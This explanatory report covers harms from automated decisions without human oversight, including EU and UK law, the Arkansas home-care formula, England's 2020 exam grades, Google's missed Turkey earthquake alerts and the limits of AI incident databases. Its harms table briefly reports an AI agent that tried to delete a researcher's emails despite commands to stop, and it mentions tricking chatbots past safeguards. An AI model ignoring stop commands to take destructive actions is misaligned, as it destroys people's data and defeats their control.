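# Harms from Automated Decisions Made Without Human Oversight

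## What counts as a decision made without human oversight?

An automated decision is a decision or action that software puts into effect, whether the software follows fixed rules or a model trained on data. Welfare agencies use such software to stop payments, banks to freeze accounts and employers to reject applicants. It also drives cars, and companies now let AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, accounts or other computers) make changes to live software. Much of this happens before a person has reviewed it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the legal concern about such decisions to a French statute of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour solely on automated processing.

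People often disagree about whether a decision was made "without human oversight", because most automated systems involve a person at some point. The dispute is about what that person could see and do.

### One stopped payment, four arrangements

A welfare agency might stop a benefit payment because tax records seem to show that the claimant earns too much. A caseworker may read the file, compare the records, perhaps phone the claimant, and stop the payment, using software only to store the file.

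A benefits agency might use software to compare records and propose stopping a claimant's payments. If payments continue until a caseworker approves the proposal, the agency has a human in the loop. If the software stops payments by itself, but a caseworker watches the list of pending stops and can cancel any of them before it takes effect, the agency has a human on the loop. If no caseworker watches the list, the human is out of the loop, and the claimant may be the first person to notice that a payment has stopped.

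The easiest way to tell these apart is to ask what happens when the caseworker is off sick.

| Arrangement | Who stops the payment | If the caseworker does nothing | CSET level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Caseworker | Payment continues | None: no AI system acts |
| Human in the loop | Caseworker, on the software's proposal | Payment continues | 3 |
| Human on the loop | Software, with a caseworker watching | Payment stops | 2 |
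| Human out of the loop | Software | Payment stops | 1 |

The last column comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose annotators code cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* page gives three levels of autonomy, of which Level 1 is the most autonomous. At Level 1, the system operates with no "simultaneous" human oversight, so a later appeal hearing does not change the level. At Level 2, a person actively observes the system and can override it in real time. At Level 3, the system offers suggestions to a person who "actively chooses to proceed". Two annotators classify each incident independently, but they can seldom tell from news reports how active the choice was.

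### Nominal oversight

Suppose the agency requires a caseworker to approve every stop the software proposes, and it proposes 400 a day. In a seven-hour day, that leaves 63 seconds for each. The caseworker sees a name and a risk score on the screen, but not the tax record behind them, and has signed all 400 files by evening.

Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for a decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. Lacking any one of these is enough, so a caseworker who has time and the full records but may not reject a proposal still provides only nominal oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is a separate problem because it can affect a reviewer who has the time, information and authority to disagree.

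A signature on the file does not show whether a person really oversaw the decision, because a careful review and a one-second click leave the same mark. Better evidence would be how long reviewers spent, what their screens showed, and how often they overrode the system, meaning they changed what it decided or proposed. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, proposes that a reviewer should depart from the system "often enough to prove the route is real". The override rate is worth checking, but it is poor evidence on its own. A caseworker who overrides 2 proposals in 300 may be paying no attention or may be supervising good software, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the 300 were wrong.

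Organisations also mislabel how much human oversight their decisions get. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its key finding that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, but that the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. Findings from 30 employers can't establish a rate for the whole labour market, but they show that an employer's own description of its system is weak evidence of human oversight.

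### The European test: Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law has had to turn these distinctions into rules a court can apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, such as their reliability, health or economic situation. The Article applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Stopping a benefit plainly has legal effects, unlike most film recommendations.

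Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads it as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A welfare agency that stops payments without human review may therefore be acting lawfully, if a statute allows it and provides suitable safeguards. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome.

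Most disputes are about the word "solely" in Article 22. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2017 required human involvement to be meaningful, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having somebody press a button, as a literal reading would allow. Rijo explains that Article 22 still applies when the person simply approves whatever the software produces. While the UK still applied the EU rule, the ICO similarly advised that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Hennis reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking the rule through fully automated decisions about drivers, and that Uber is appealing.

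The question is harder when one company's software produces the score and another company's employee acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

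In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Article 22 of the GDPR therefore binds the agency, even if the lender decides whether to grant the loan. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

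The CJEU's reason was largely practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. The court saw a risk that companies would use this gap to circumvent the Article. In a later case, decided in February 2025, it also addressed the trade-secret defence. Rijo reports that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and must submit any claim of secrecy to the authority or court instead of using it to refuse an answer.

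*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a case note, points out that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan in SCHUFA. The ruling depended on how much the score determined the result, and did not require showing that the employee was careless. The same test is useful for the welfare agency. If caseworkers nearly always follow a contractor's fraud score, the contractor's software may have made the decision before the file reached them. The test's weakness is the phrase "draws strongly", to which the judges attached no figure. A bank that refuses 97% of low scorers would surely meet the test, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60% would.

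Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but a draft compromise among the member states left that proposal out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, with three-way talks between the EU institutions still to come. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

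### The British test: meaningful human involvement

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

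The law restricts these decisions less than in the EU. An organisation may generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it tells people about them and lets them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Ministers may also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on which kinds of cases count as having meaningful human involvement, so the definition can change without a new Act.

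The statute leaves "meaningful" undefined. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) fills the gap with five criteria. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- have the ability to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
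- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The requirements for meaningful human involvement apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering the data does not count. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. This is meaningful involvement. In another, a bank's software sets credit limits and a person reviews them only if the customer complains, which does not count as meaningful involvement.

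These criteria are stricter than the definitions of the four arrangements. Having a human in the loop meets them only if that person gives each decision a real review. A caseworker who watches a list of pending stops and opens one file in twenty is on the loop by CSET's definition, but by the ICO's reasoning the other nineteen decisions are solely automated.

The same Act sets a much weaker test of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely" automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Apparently, an opportunity would count even if nobody used it, and a review by the caseworker with 63 seconds per file would probably count too.

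The ICO's criteria are not yet final. The ICO consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026). *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) states that the previous guidance will remain available until the new version is complete. The ICO will then draw on the new guidance for a statutory code of practice.

### Simple rules, and the word "unsupervised"

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) explains that automated decision-making need not involve complex algorithms or AI, and that a simple fault such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people. A fixed rule that compares two databases can stop ten thousand payments as easily as a neural network can.

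British law may nevertheless exclude some simple rules. In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule a human has already set is not making its own decision, as when a shop's system accepts some payment cards and rejects others. This reasoning works less well for a rule that stops a benefit when recorded income passes a limit. An official chose the limit, but no official considered whether the claimant's record was correct. The claimant loses the same money whether a fixed rule or a trained model stops the benefit, so a study of harm should include both.

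A decision is unsupervised if nobody reviewed or watched it at the time. This sense of the word is unrelated to unsupervised learning, which is a method of training models on data without labelled answers. A model trained by supervised learning can make unsupervised decisions, and so can a spreadsheet formula.

### Errors, harms and what to divide them by

Measuring the harm requires a few more terms, which a hypothetical month at the welfare agency can illustrate. The software checks 10,000 payments and stops 300. Those 300 are adverse decisions, meaning decisions that take something from a person or refuse them something. Caseworkers then carefully decide all 10,000 cases again, which is called re-adjudication. They find that 60 of the 300 claimants whose payments were stopped were entitled to the money, and that 40 of the 9,700 who were paid had no right to it.

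| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The software acts against someone it should have left alone | 60 wrongful stops |
| False negative | The software leaves alone a case it should have acted on | 40 missed cases |
| Error | A wrong decision of either kind | 100 |
| Error rate | Errors as a share of all decisions | 100 in 10,000, or 1% |
| Harm | Damage that a decision causes to someone | 45 claimants who could not pay their rent |
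| Exposure | The occasions on which harm could have occurred | 10,000 decisions |
| Harm rate | Harm divided by exposure | 45 in 10,000, or 0.45% |
| Incident | A reported event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or nearly did | 1 newspaper story about all 45 |

Errors outnumber harms because the agency restored 15 of the wrongly stopped payments before the rent fell due, and because the table includes only harm to claimants, not the cost to the public of the 40 missed cases. CSET defines AI harm even more narrowly, requiring an entity that experienced harm and a direct link between that harm and an AI system's behaviour. If the agency's income rule fell outside CSET's definition of an AI system, the 45 unpaid rents would not count as AI harm.

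An error rate can look low or high depending on the denominator. The 60 wrongful stops affected 0.6% of the 9,720 claimants who were entitled to their money, but they made up 20% of the software's 300 stops. Both figures are accurate, so the agency could publish the first and its critics the second.

In practice, hardly anyone re-decides every case, so the figure usually available is the reversal rate, the share of re-examined decisions that a reviewer or tribunal overturns. If 50 of the 300 claimants appeal and 30 win, the reversal rate is 60%, three times the true share of wrongful stops, because people with a good case were more likely to appeal. The two figures would match only if the appellants were typical and the tribunal were always right. The other 30 people whose payments the software wrongly stopped never appealed, so they do not appear in the appeal statistics.

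## Which harms arise, and how does an error become one?

Whether a later correction can help depends largely on what the person lost to the automated decision. All but the first example below come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Most of these examples are reports or allegations, not settled findings.

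| Harm | Example | What a correction can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Money or services lost | Arkansas cut a disabled man's paid home care from 56 hours a week to 32 | Future hours, not the care he missed |
| False accusation | Maryland police wrongly arrested a woman after a facial recognition lead | Her record, not her time in custody |
| Exclusion from work or accounts | Discord, a chat platform, wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images | The account |
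| Physical injury | Two Waymo robotaxis contributed to a collision that injured a San Francisco cyclist | Medical costs at most |
| Destroyed data | An AI agent tried to delete a Meta research director's emails despite commands to stop | Whatever has a backup |
| Omission | Google's alert system sent no urgent earthquake warning to millions of people in Turkey | Nothing |

One decision can cause several of these harms, as the cuts in Arkansas did.

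### How Arkansas cut home care

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people wash, eat and move about at home. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of care they needed.

In January 2016 the state began using a formula to make this decision, which the Arkansas Supreme Court described in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A nurse recorded answers to 286 questions, and software used them to place the person in one of 23 tiers. Each tier had a fixed weekly allowance, ranging from 6 hours in the lowest tier to 81 in the highest. Nurses still visited every beneficiary, but they could not change a tier they thought was wrong.

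Only about 60 of the answers affected the result. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours of care a month. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition had not changed (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*). Louella Jones went from 40 hours to 19. She testified that she went without food because she could not prepare it, and that sitting in soiled clothes irritated her skin. The Arkansas Supreme Court agreed that money could not make up for such injuries.

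The plaintiffs said that by May 2016 the formula had cut hours for 47% of beneficiaries and raised them for 43%. One of their lawyers says in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of 8,000 people faced cuts. Neither figure is an error rate, because some cuts may have been right and some increases wrong. Only deciding the cases again could show which decisions were wrong.

One fault in the system emerged in October 2016, at a federal trial over the care of an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had led the assessment's design, to work out her tier from her answers. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation.

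A contractor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes problems. Fries later reported to the state that this omission had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. The contractor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, an error that emerged only after the trial. It produced wrong results for hundreds of people, in most cases lowering their hours.

The contractor accepted that the cerebral palsy fault was its mistake. Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error, because New York used the same version and a state could reasonably choose it. The 19% are people who fared worse than they would have under the more widely used version. Whether the formula wronged all of them depends on which version one thinks Arkansas should have used.

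The courts never ruled on the formula's accuracy. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs because the state had given her inadequate notice, but rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards. A state judge barred the formula in May 2018 because the state had not properly announced it, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. A December 2015 letter had told beneficiaries that only the name of their services was changing.

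### Where a reviewer could have stopped the harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts the causes of AI harm into six mechanisms and uses the term "chain of harm" for the events between deploying a system and someone getting hurt. In Arkansas, a person could have broken the chain at several points.

The harm often begins when the software lacks a relevant fact. One Arkansas assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. The answer was literally true, but a nurse with the power to set the patient's hours of care would have known to ignore it. Brown and colleagues point out that such tools may also stop agencies from asking follow-up questions, so the claimant gets no chance to supply the missing fact.

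Agencies also apply rules beyond their purpose. According to the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), many states adopt an assessment tool that another state uses and that was trained on that state's historical data. Houston's school district scored teachers by their pupils' test results to award bonuses, then used similar methods to punish teachers. A reviewer handling one file might not notice such a mismatch, so somebody has to check the tool itself. Nobody did in Idaho, where a judge found that the state had built its home-care budget formula on a small, unrepresentative set of data. Brown and colleagues add that the state skipped the yearly recalibration it knew the formula needed.

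A wrong decision does little damage until somebody enforces it. After 2018, Arkansas moved to a different system, which found 30% of the people on its Medicaid home-care programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, and the state ignored more than 20 warnings that this was illegal, according to the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. The state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). If a caseworker had needed to approve each cut, people would have kept their care while they waited. The state would have paid for some ineligible people during that time, but that loss is much easier to make up for than a week without help getting out of bed.

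Automation can also shift the burden of proof. A caseworker who accuses someone of fraud can be asked for the evidence, but Gilman describes how computer-written notices in Michigan's unemployment system led people to admit fraud without meaning to. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the formula's result.

De Liban counted 196 people in Arkansas who appealed a decision. Nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. This reversal rate of below 5% probably understates the share of wrong decisions, because neither the claimants nor the people hearing the appeals could see the faults in the software.

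Finally, the operator may get no signal that anything is wrong. Arkansas had not projected how large the cuts would be. De Liban says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain the algorithm's mechanics. Once the cerebral palsy fault was known, some officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to a correction.

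Arkansas's nurses saw patients with cerebral palsy lose hours of care for no reason, and told people that the computer had made the cuts. Noticing an error helps only if someone can act on the report. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, recommends trying a system in a few small counties first and watching for sharp drops in eligibility. That would catch a mass error without a review of every file, but it would not catch a fault affecting a few hundred people.

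The nurses had not necessarily allocated care well. The state said their discretion invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although beneficiaries replied that the state had produced no evidence of bias. A federal official later told Arkansas that returning to the nurses' discretion was not an option, according to Arkansas Online's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

### Why one system's errors hit the same people

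Clerks make mistakes too, but different clerks tend to make different ones. Suppose 100 clerks each decide 1,000 applications, and each wrongly refuses a random 2%. A single software system decides another 100,000 and also wrongly refuses 2%, but its errors all fall on people with the same unusual feature, such as wages from two employers in one week. Both arrangements produce 2,000 wrongful refusals. If everyone wrongly refused applies again with the same details, different clerks would wrongly refuse about 40 of their 2,000, while the same software would refuse all 2,000 of its own again.

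| Attempt | Still refused by clerks | Still refused by software |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | 40 | 2,000 |
| Third | About 1 | 2,000 |

A new clerk has a 2% chance of repeating the mistake, so of the 2,000 applicants, about 40 fail twice and about one fails three times. The software makes the same mistake every time. Its errors are correlated, meaning that one failure makes another more likely. Applying to another office doesn't help if it uses the same software.

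The software is wrong about 2% of applicants overall, but it is wrong about every applicant who has two employers. An auditor who drew 100 files at random would find two errors on average and might dismiss them as bad luck.

Real clerks are less independent of each other than this example assumes. They share manuals, training and prejudices, so more than 40 people would probably fail twice. Software is also easier to fix once someone has found the fault, because a single repair can correct all 2,000 cases, while an agency would have to retrain its clerks one by one.

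The rule used to set England's exam grades in 2020 could look reasonable on average and still fail a particular kind of pupil. The pandemic had stopped that summer's A-levels, the exams that universities use to choose students, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Their estimates were generous, with 65% at grade B or above, compared with 51.6% in 2019, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year* (2020). Ofqual, the exam regulator, said that results had never improved so much in a single year.

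Ofqual (2020) explained to schools that the correction had three stages. Exam boards first looked up what share of a school's pupils had earned each grade in the subject in previous years. They then adjusted those shares if the new pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Finally, they assigned the resulting grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

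If a school's record allowed for one A in a class of 20, but the teacher thought three pupils deserved one, the pupils ranked second and third would get a B, however good their work was. Running the formula again would give them the same grades.

The process lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). The share of A* and A grades fell from 37.7% to 27.6%. Critics said the system penalised pupils at historically lower-performing schools, as Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* reports.

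In *Annex Q* (2020), Ofqual compared the grade adjustments for richer and poorer pupils and found them similar overall. Reductions at A and A* were larger for better-off pupils, while those at lower grades were larger for poorer pupils. This is good evidence against a simple bias towards the rich, but it doesn't answer the critics, because an exceptional pupil at a weak school can lose two grades without noticeably changing the average for poorer pupils.

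Nobody can calculate an error rate for these grades, because no pupil sat the exams. Some of the teachers' grades that the formula lowered had surely been too high. On 17 August 2020 the authorities decided to award the teachers' grades instead, and pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review* attributes the decision to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Pupils whom the formula had wronged got their grades back, but the change also meant accepting teachers' generous grades for everyone else.

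### How cheaper decisions can increase total harm

Software makes each decision cheaper, so organisations tend to make more of them. The total number of errors rises if the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

If an agency can afford to have caseworkers check 10,000 claimants a year, and they wrongly stop 3% of the payments, 300 people lose money. If software then checks 200,000 claimants and wrongly stops 1%, 2,000 people lose money, even though the agency could truthfully report that its error rate had fallen by two-thirds. The number of accusations can grow in a similar way. Brown and colleagues note that Michigan's fraud system made roughly 48,000 accusations, five times as many as its predecessor.

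More frequent checks have a similar effect. Axios reports that Medicaid and SNAP, the US food assistance programme, will start checking eligibility more often in 2027, and that states are giving some of this work to AI. If each check wrongly removes a random 1% of claimants, a second yearly check nearly doubles a claimant's yearly risk, from 1% to 1.99%. If both checks tend to make errors on the same people, the second adds almost no risk for most claimants, but removes the same 1% again soon after they regain their benefits.

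Extra decisions can also do good, for instance by finding people the agency underpays, so a rise in total harm is not enough to show that the agency should have kept its caseworkers. But total harm can rise even while the error rate falls, so a lower error rate does not by itself show that claimants are safer.

### When the system does nothing

Someone who should have received a warning but didn't may have no decision to dispute, unlike a claimant who loses a benefit.

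Android Earthquake Alerts, a Google service, uses the motion sensors in phones to detect shaking so it can warn people before the strongest waves reach them. It was running on 6 February 2023, when two huge earthquakes struck Turkey. More than 70% of phones there use Android, according to TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake*.

The first quake had a magnitude of 7.8. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that the software estimated 4.5 after about seven seconds and never went above 4.9. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 7.8 quake shakes the ground with roughly 800 times the amplitude of a 4.9.

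Google's system sent 469 "Take Action" alerts, its highest level, for the first quake, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*. About 10 million people were close enough to get that alert, which could have given them up to 35 seconds to find safety, Android Authority reports. The quake came before dawn, and "Take Action" is the only alert that wakes people whose phones are on silent. Half a million phones got a quieter notice meant for light shaking. The system also underestimated the second quake, at magnitude 6.3 instead of 7.5, and sent 8,158 "Take Action" alerts.

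More than 55,000 people died in the two earthquakes. Nobody knows how many a warning would have saved, since people nearest the epicentre would have had the least time and many buildings collapsed. But the missing alerts were avoidable in principle. When Google later simulated the first quake with improved software, the system sent 10 million top-level alerts and 67 million lower-level ones, according to 9to5Google.

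Google said in its defence that tuning the algorithms is difficult for every earthquake warning system. This is partly fair, because people learn to ignore a system that warns too readily.

Requiring a person to approve the alert would not have helped here, since reading the data and deciding could have taken the whole 35 seconds. People could have helped earlier, by testing the software on recordings of large earthquakes, or afterwards, by comparing its estimates with those of seismologists. That comparison would have exposed the gap between the software's estimate of 4.9 and the seismologists' 7.8 within hours, but Google took more than two years to admit the failure.

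In May 2026 a name-reading system, apparently using AI, reportedly skipped and misannounced graduates at a ceremony at Glendale Community College in Arizona, according to Atherton. The graduates were waiting to hear their names in front of an audience, so the omissions were much easier to notice than those in southern Turkey, where someone asleep had no way of knowing that a phone should have rung.

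## What do the incident databases show, and what do they miss?

Researchers who want to know how often automated systems cause harm usually start with public databases of AI incidents, which consist mostly of news reports. These databases help explain how a harm came about, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such harms happen, and they seldom show whether a person was overseeing the system.

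### How the databases are built

The AI Incident Database started in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. An incident is any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry may describe an unproven allegation. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most contributors seem to send in stories they happen to come across, so the database's coverage depends partly on what they read.

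The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. Another model reads the three top-ranked articles on each event and writes a title, a summary and details such as the country and the type of harm. On some entries it also adds an autonomy label, such as "human-out-of-the-loop". The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

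The third project, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, collects no incidents of its own. It uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk, severity and several other features. The repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method, in which two expert reviewers separately classified 10 incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models did at least as well against the answers the reviewers later settled on, but agreement of 0.31 is low. The test did not cover the tracker's autonomy label, which is the most relevant to oversight.

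### Why the OECD's total is so much larger

Mengesha and colleagues recorded the totals of both databases in spring 2026. The September figure comes from OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* itself.

| Database | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Spring 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| OECD monitor | Mid-September 2026 | About 17,629 incidents and hazards |

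In spring the OECD's total was ten times the AI Incident Database's, or about six times without the hazards, many of which are only warnings or opinions. Of 20 OECD entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, nine were hazards, including a UN official's call for regulation and a letter from prizewinning mathematicians about AI's effect on their field. Two entries from 12 September seem to describe the same call by AI company bosses to slow development.

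Duplicates like these arise partly because the software adds articles to an event for only four days. If a newspaper covers the resulting lawsuit six months later, the monitor is likely to log a new event. It also picks up articles that describe a general pattern, such as chatbots giving dangerous advice, rather than a single incident.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in the United States where a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained. The general stories may well describe real victims, but nobody can count them from the entries.

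Even the OECD's total is unstable. An OECD listing whose newest entry was two days later than the newest in the listings above showed about 17,048 results, almost 600 fewer. The OECD has been re-sorting its older entries, which may explain the drop.

### What the yearly increase means

The most widely quoted yearly counts come from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of AI that draws on the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of more than half each year.

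Some of this increase is surely real, because far more people and organisations now use AI. But Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, attributes part of it to closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). The OECD adds that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the data as patterns in media coverage.

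The editors' searches also affect the number of entries. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that and 148 from May to July 2026. Some of the last increase may come from these searches rather than from a sudden rise in harm. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at the local press, and then a search for older cases that foreign media had missed. In the previous quarter, Atherton had run similar searches of news from elsewhere in the Balkans.

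These searches improve the database by adding real incidents, such as those in Kosovo that were reported in Albanian. They also make it less useful for comparing countries or months, because the counts depend partly on where editors look. If an editor spent a summer searching local reports of benefit appeals just as thoroughly, the number of recorded welfare errors would probably surge.

### One entry can stand for one victim or thousands

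Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users has a single incident number in the database, as does one user's complaint about a chatbot's insult, so counting entries gives the two cases equal weight.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how many harms each entry covered. For the same question about chatbots and self-harm, the AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it had 12, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Recorded harm therefore rose sixfold if measured by entries, or at least five-thousandfold if measured by estimated harms. Neither increase is a good measure of what happened to users, since the researchers' separate estimate from usage data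 was about 4 million harmful conversations in 2025, up from 2.4 million.

The problem is probably worse for harms from automated decisions than for most other harms, because journalists usually write about the faulty rule and use two or three of its many victims as examples.

### What CSET's coding shows about oversight

CSET, the Georgetown research centre whose autonomy levels appear above, has done the most careful work on this database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) puts the number of incidents with CSET codes at 214. The AI Incident Database publishes the results by sector, and these are some of them:

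| Sector | All coded incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 |

Anyone can see an offensive search result and post a picture of it, but a refused loan usually produces a private letter that doesn't mention an algorithm. Incident counts therefore can't show that banks' software is safer than social media. Hoffmann also acknowledges that CSET did not pick these incidents at random, so they do not represent even the database. CSET's autonomy codes have the same limitation, so counting the incidents that involved a system running without oversight could not show whether such systems do more harm than supervised ones.

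Hoffmann's October 2025 study improved on this by drawing 200 incidents at random and sorting them by the six mechanisms of harm:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images |
| Misuse | A user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack | Someone interferes with a system | Tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
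| AI failure | A system errs, breaks down or is biased | Wrongful arrests after false face matches |
| Failure of human oversight | A person supervising a system misses or accepts its errors | Test staff confirming a flawed program's cheating accusations |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where it is used | Starbucks' scheduling software giving staff erratic hours |

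AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the categories overlap.

Not all of the 89 failures involved unsupervised software. Hoffmann treats wrongful arrests based on facial recognition as AI failures, although a police officer made each arrest. The same category includes the Arkansas home-care formula, which nurses could not override, and would include a driverless car that hit something with nobody watching.

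Failures of human oversight are also easy to misread, because the category requires a person who was supposed to catch the error. An agency could therefore eliminate such failures from its record by removing all its reviewers, even if the harm continued. In the cheating case, voice recognition software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test that immigrants to Britain took for their visas. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, and they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. If the testing company had let the software decide alone, the same harm would have counted only as an AI failure.

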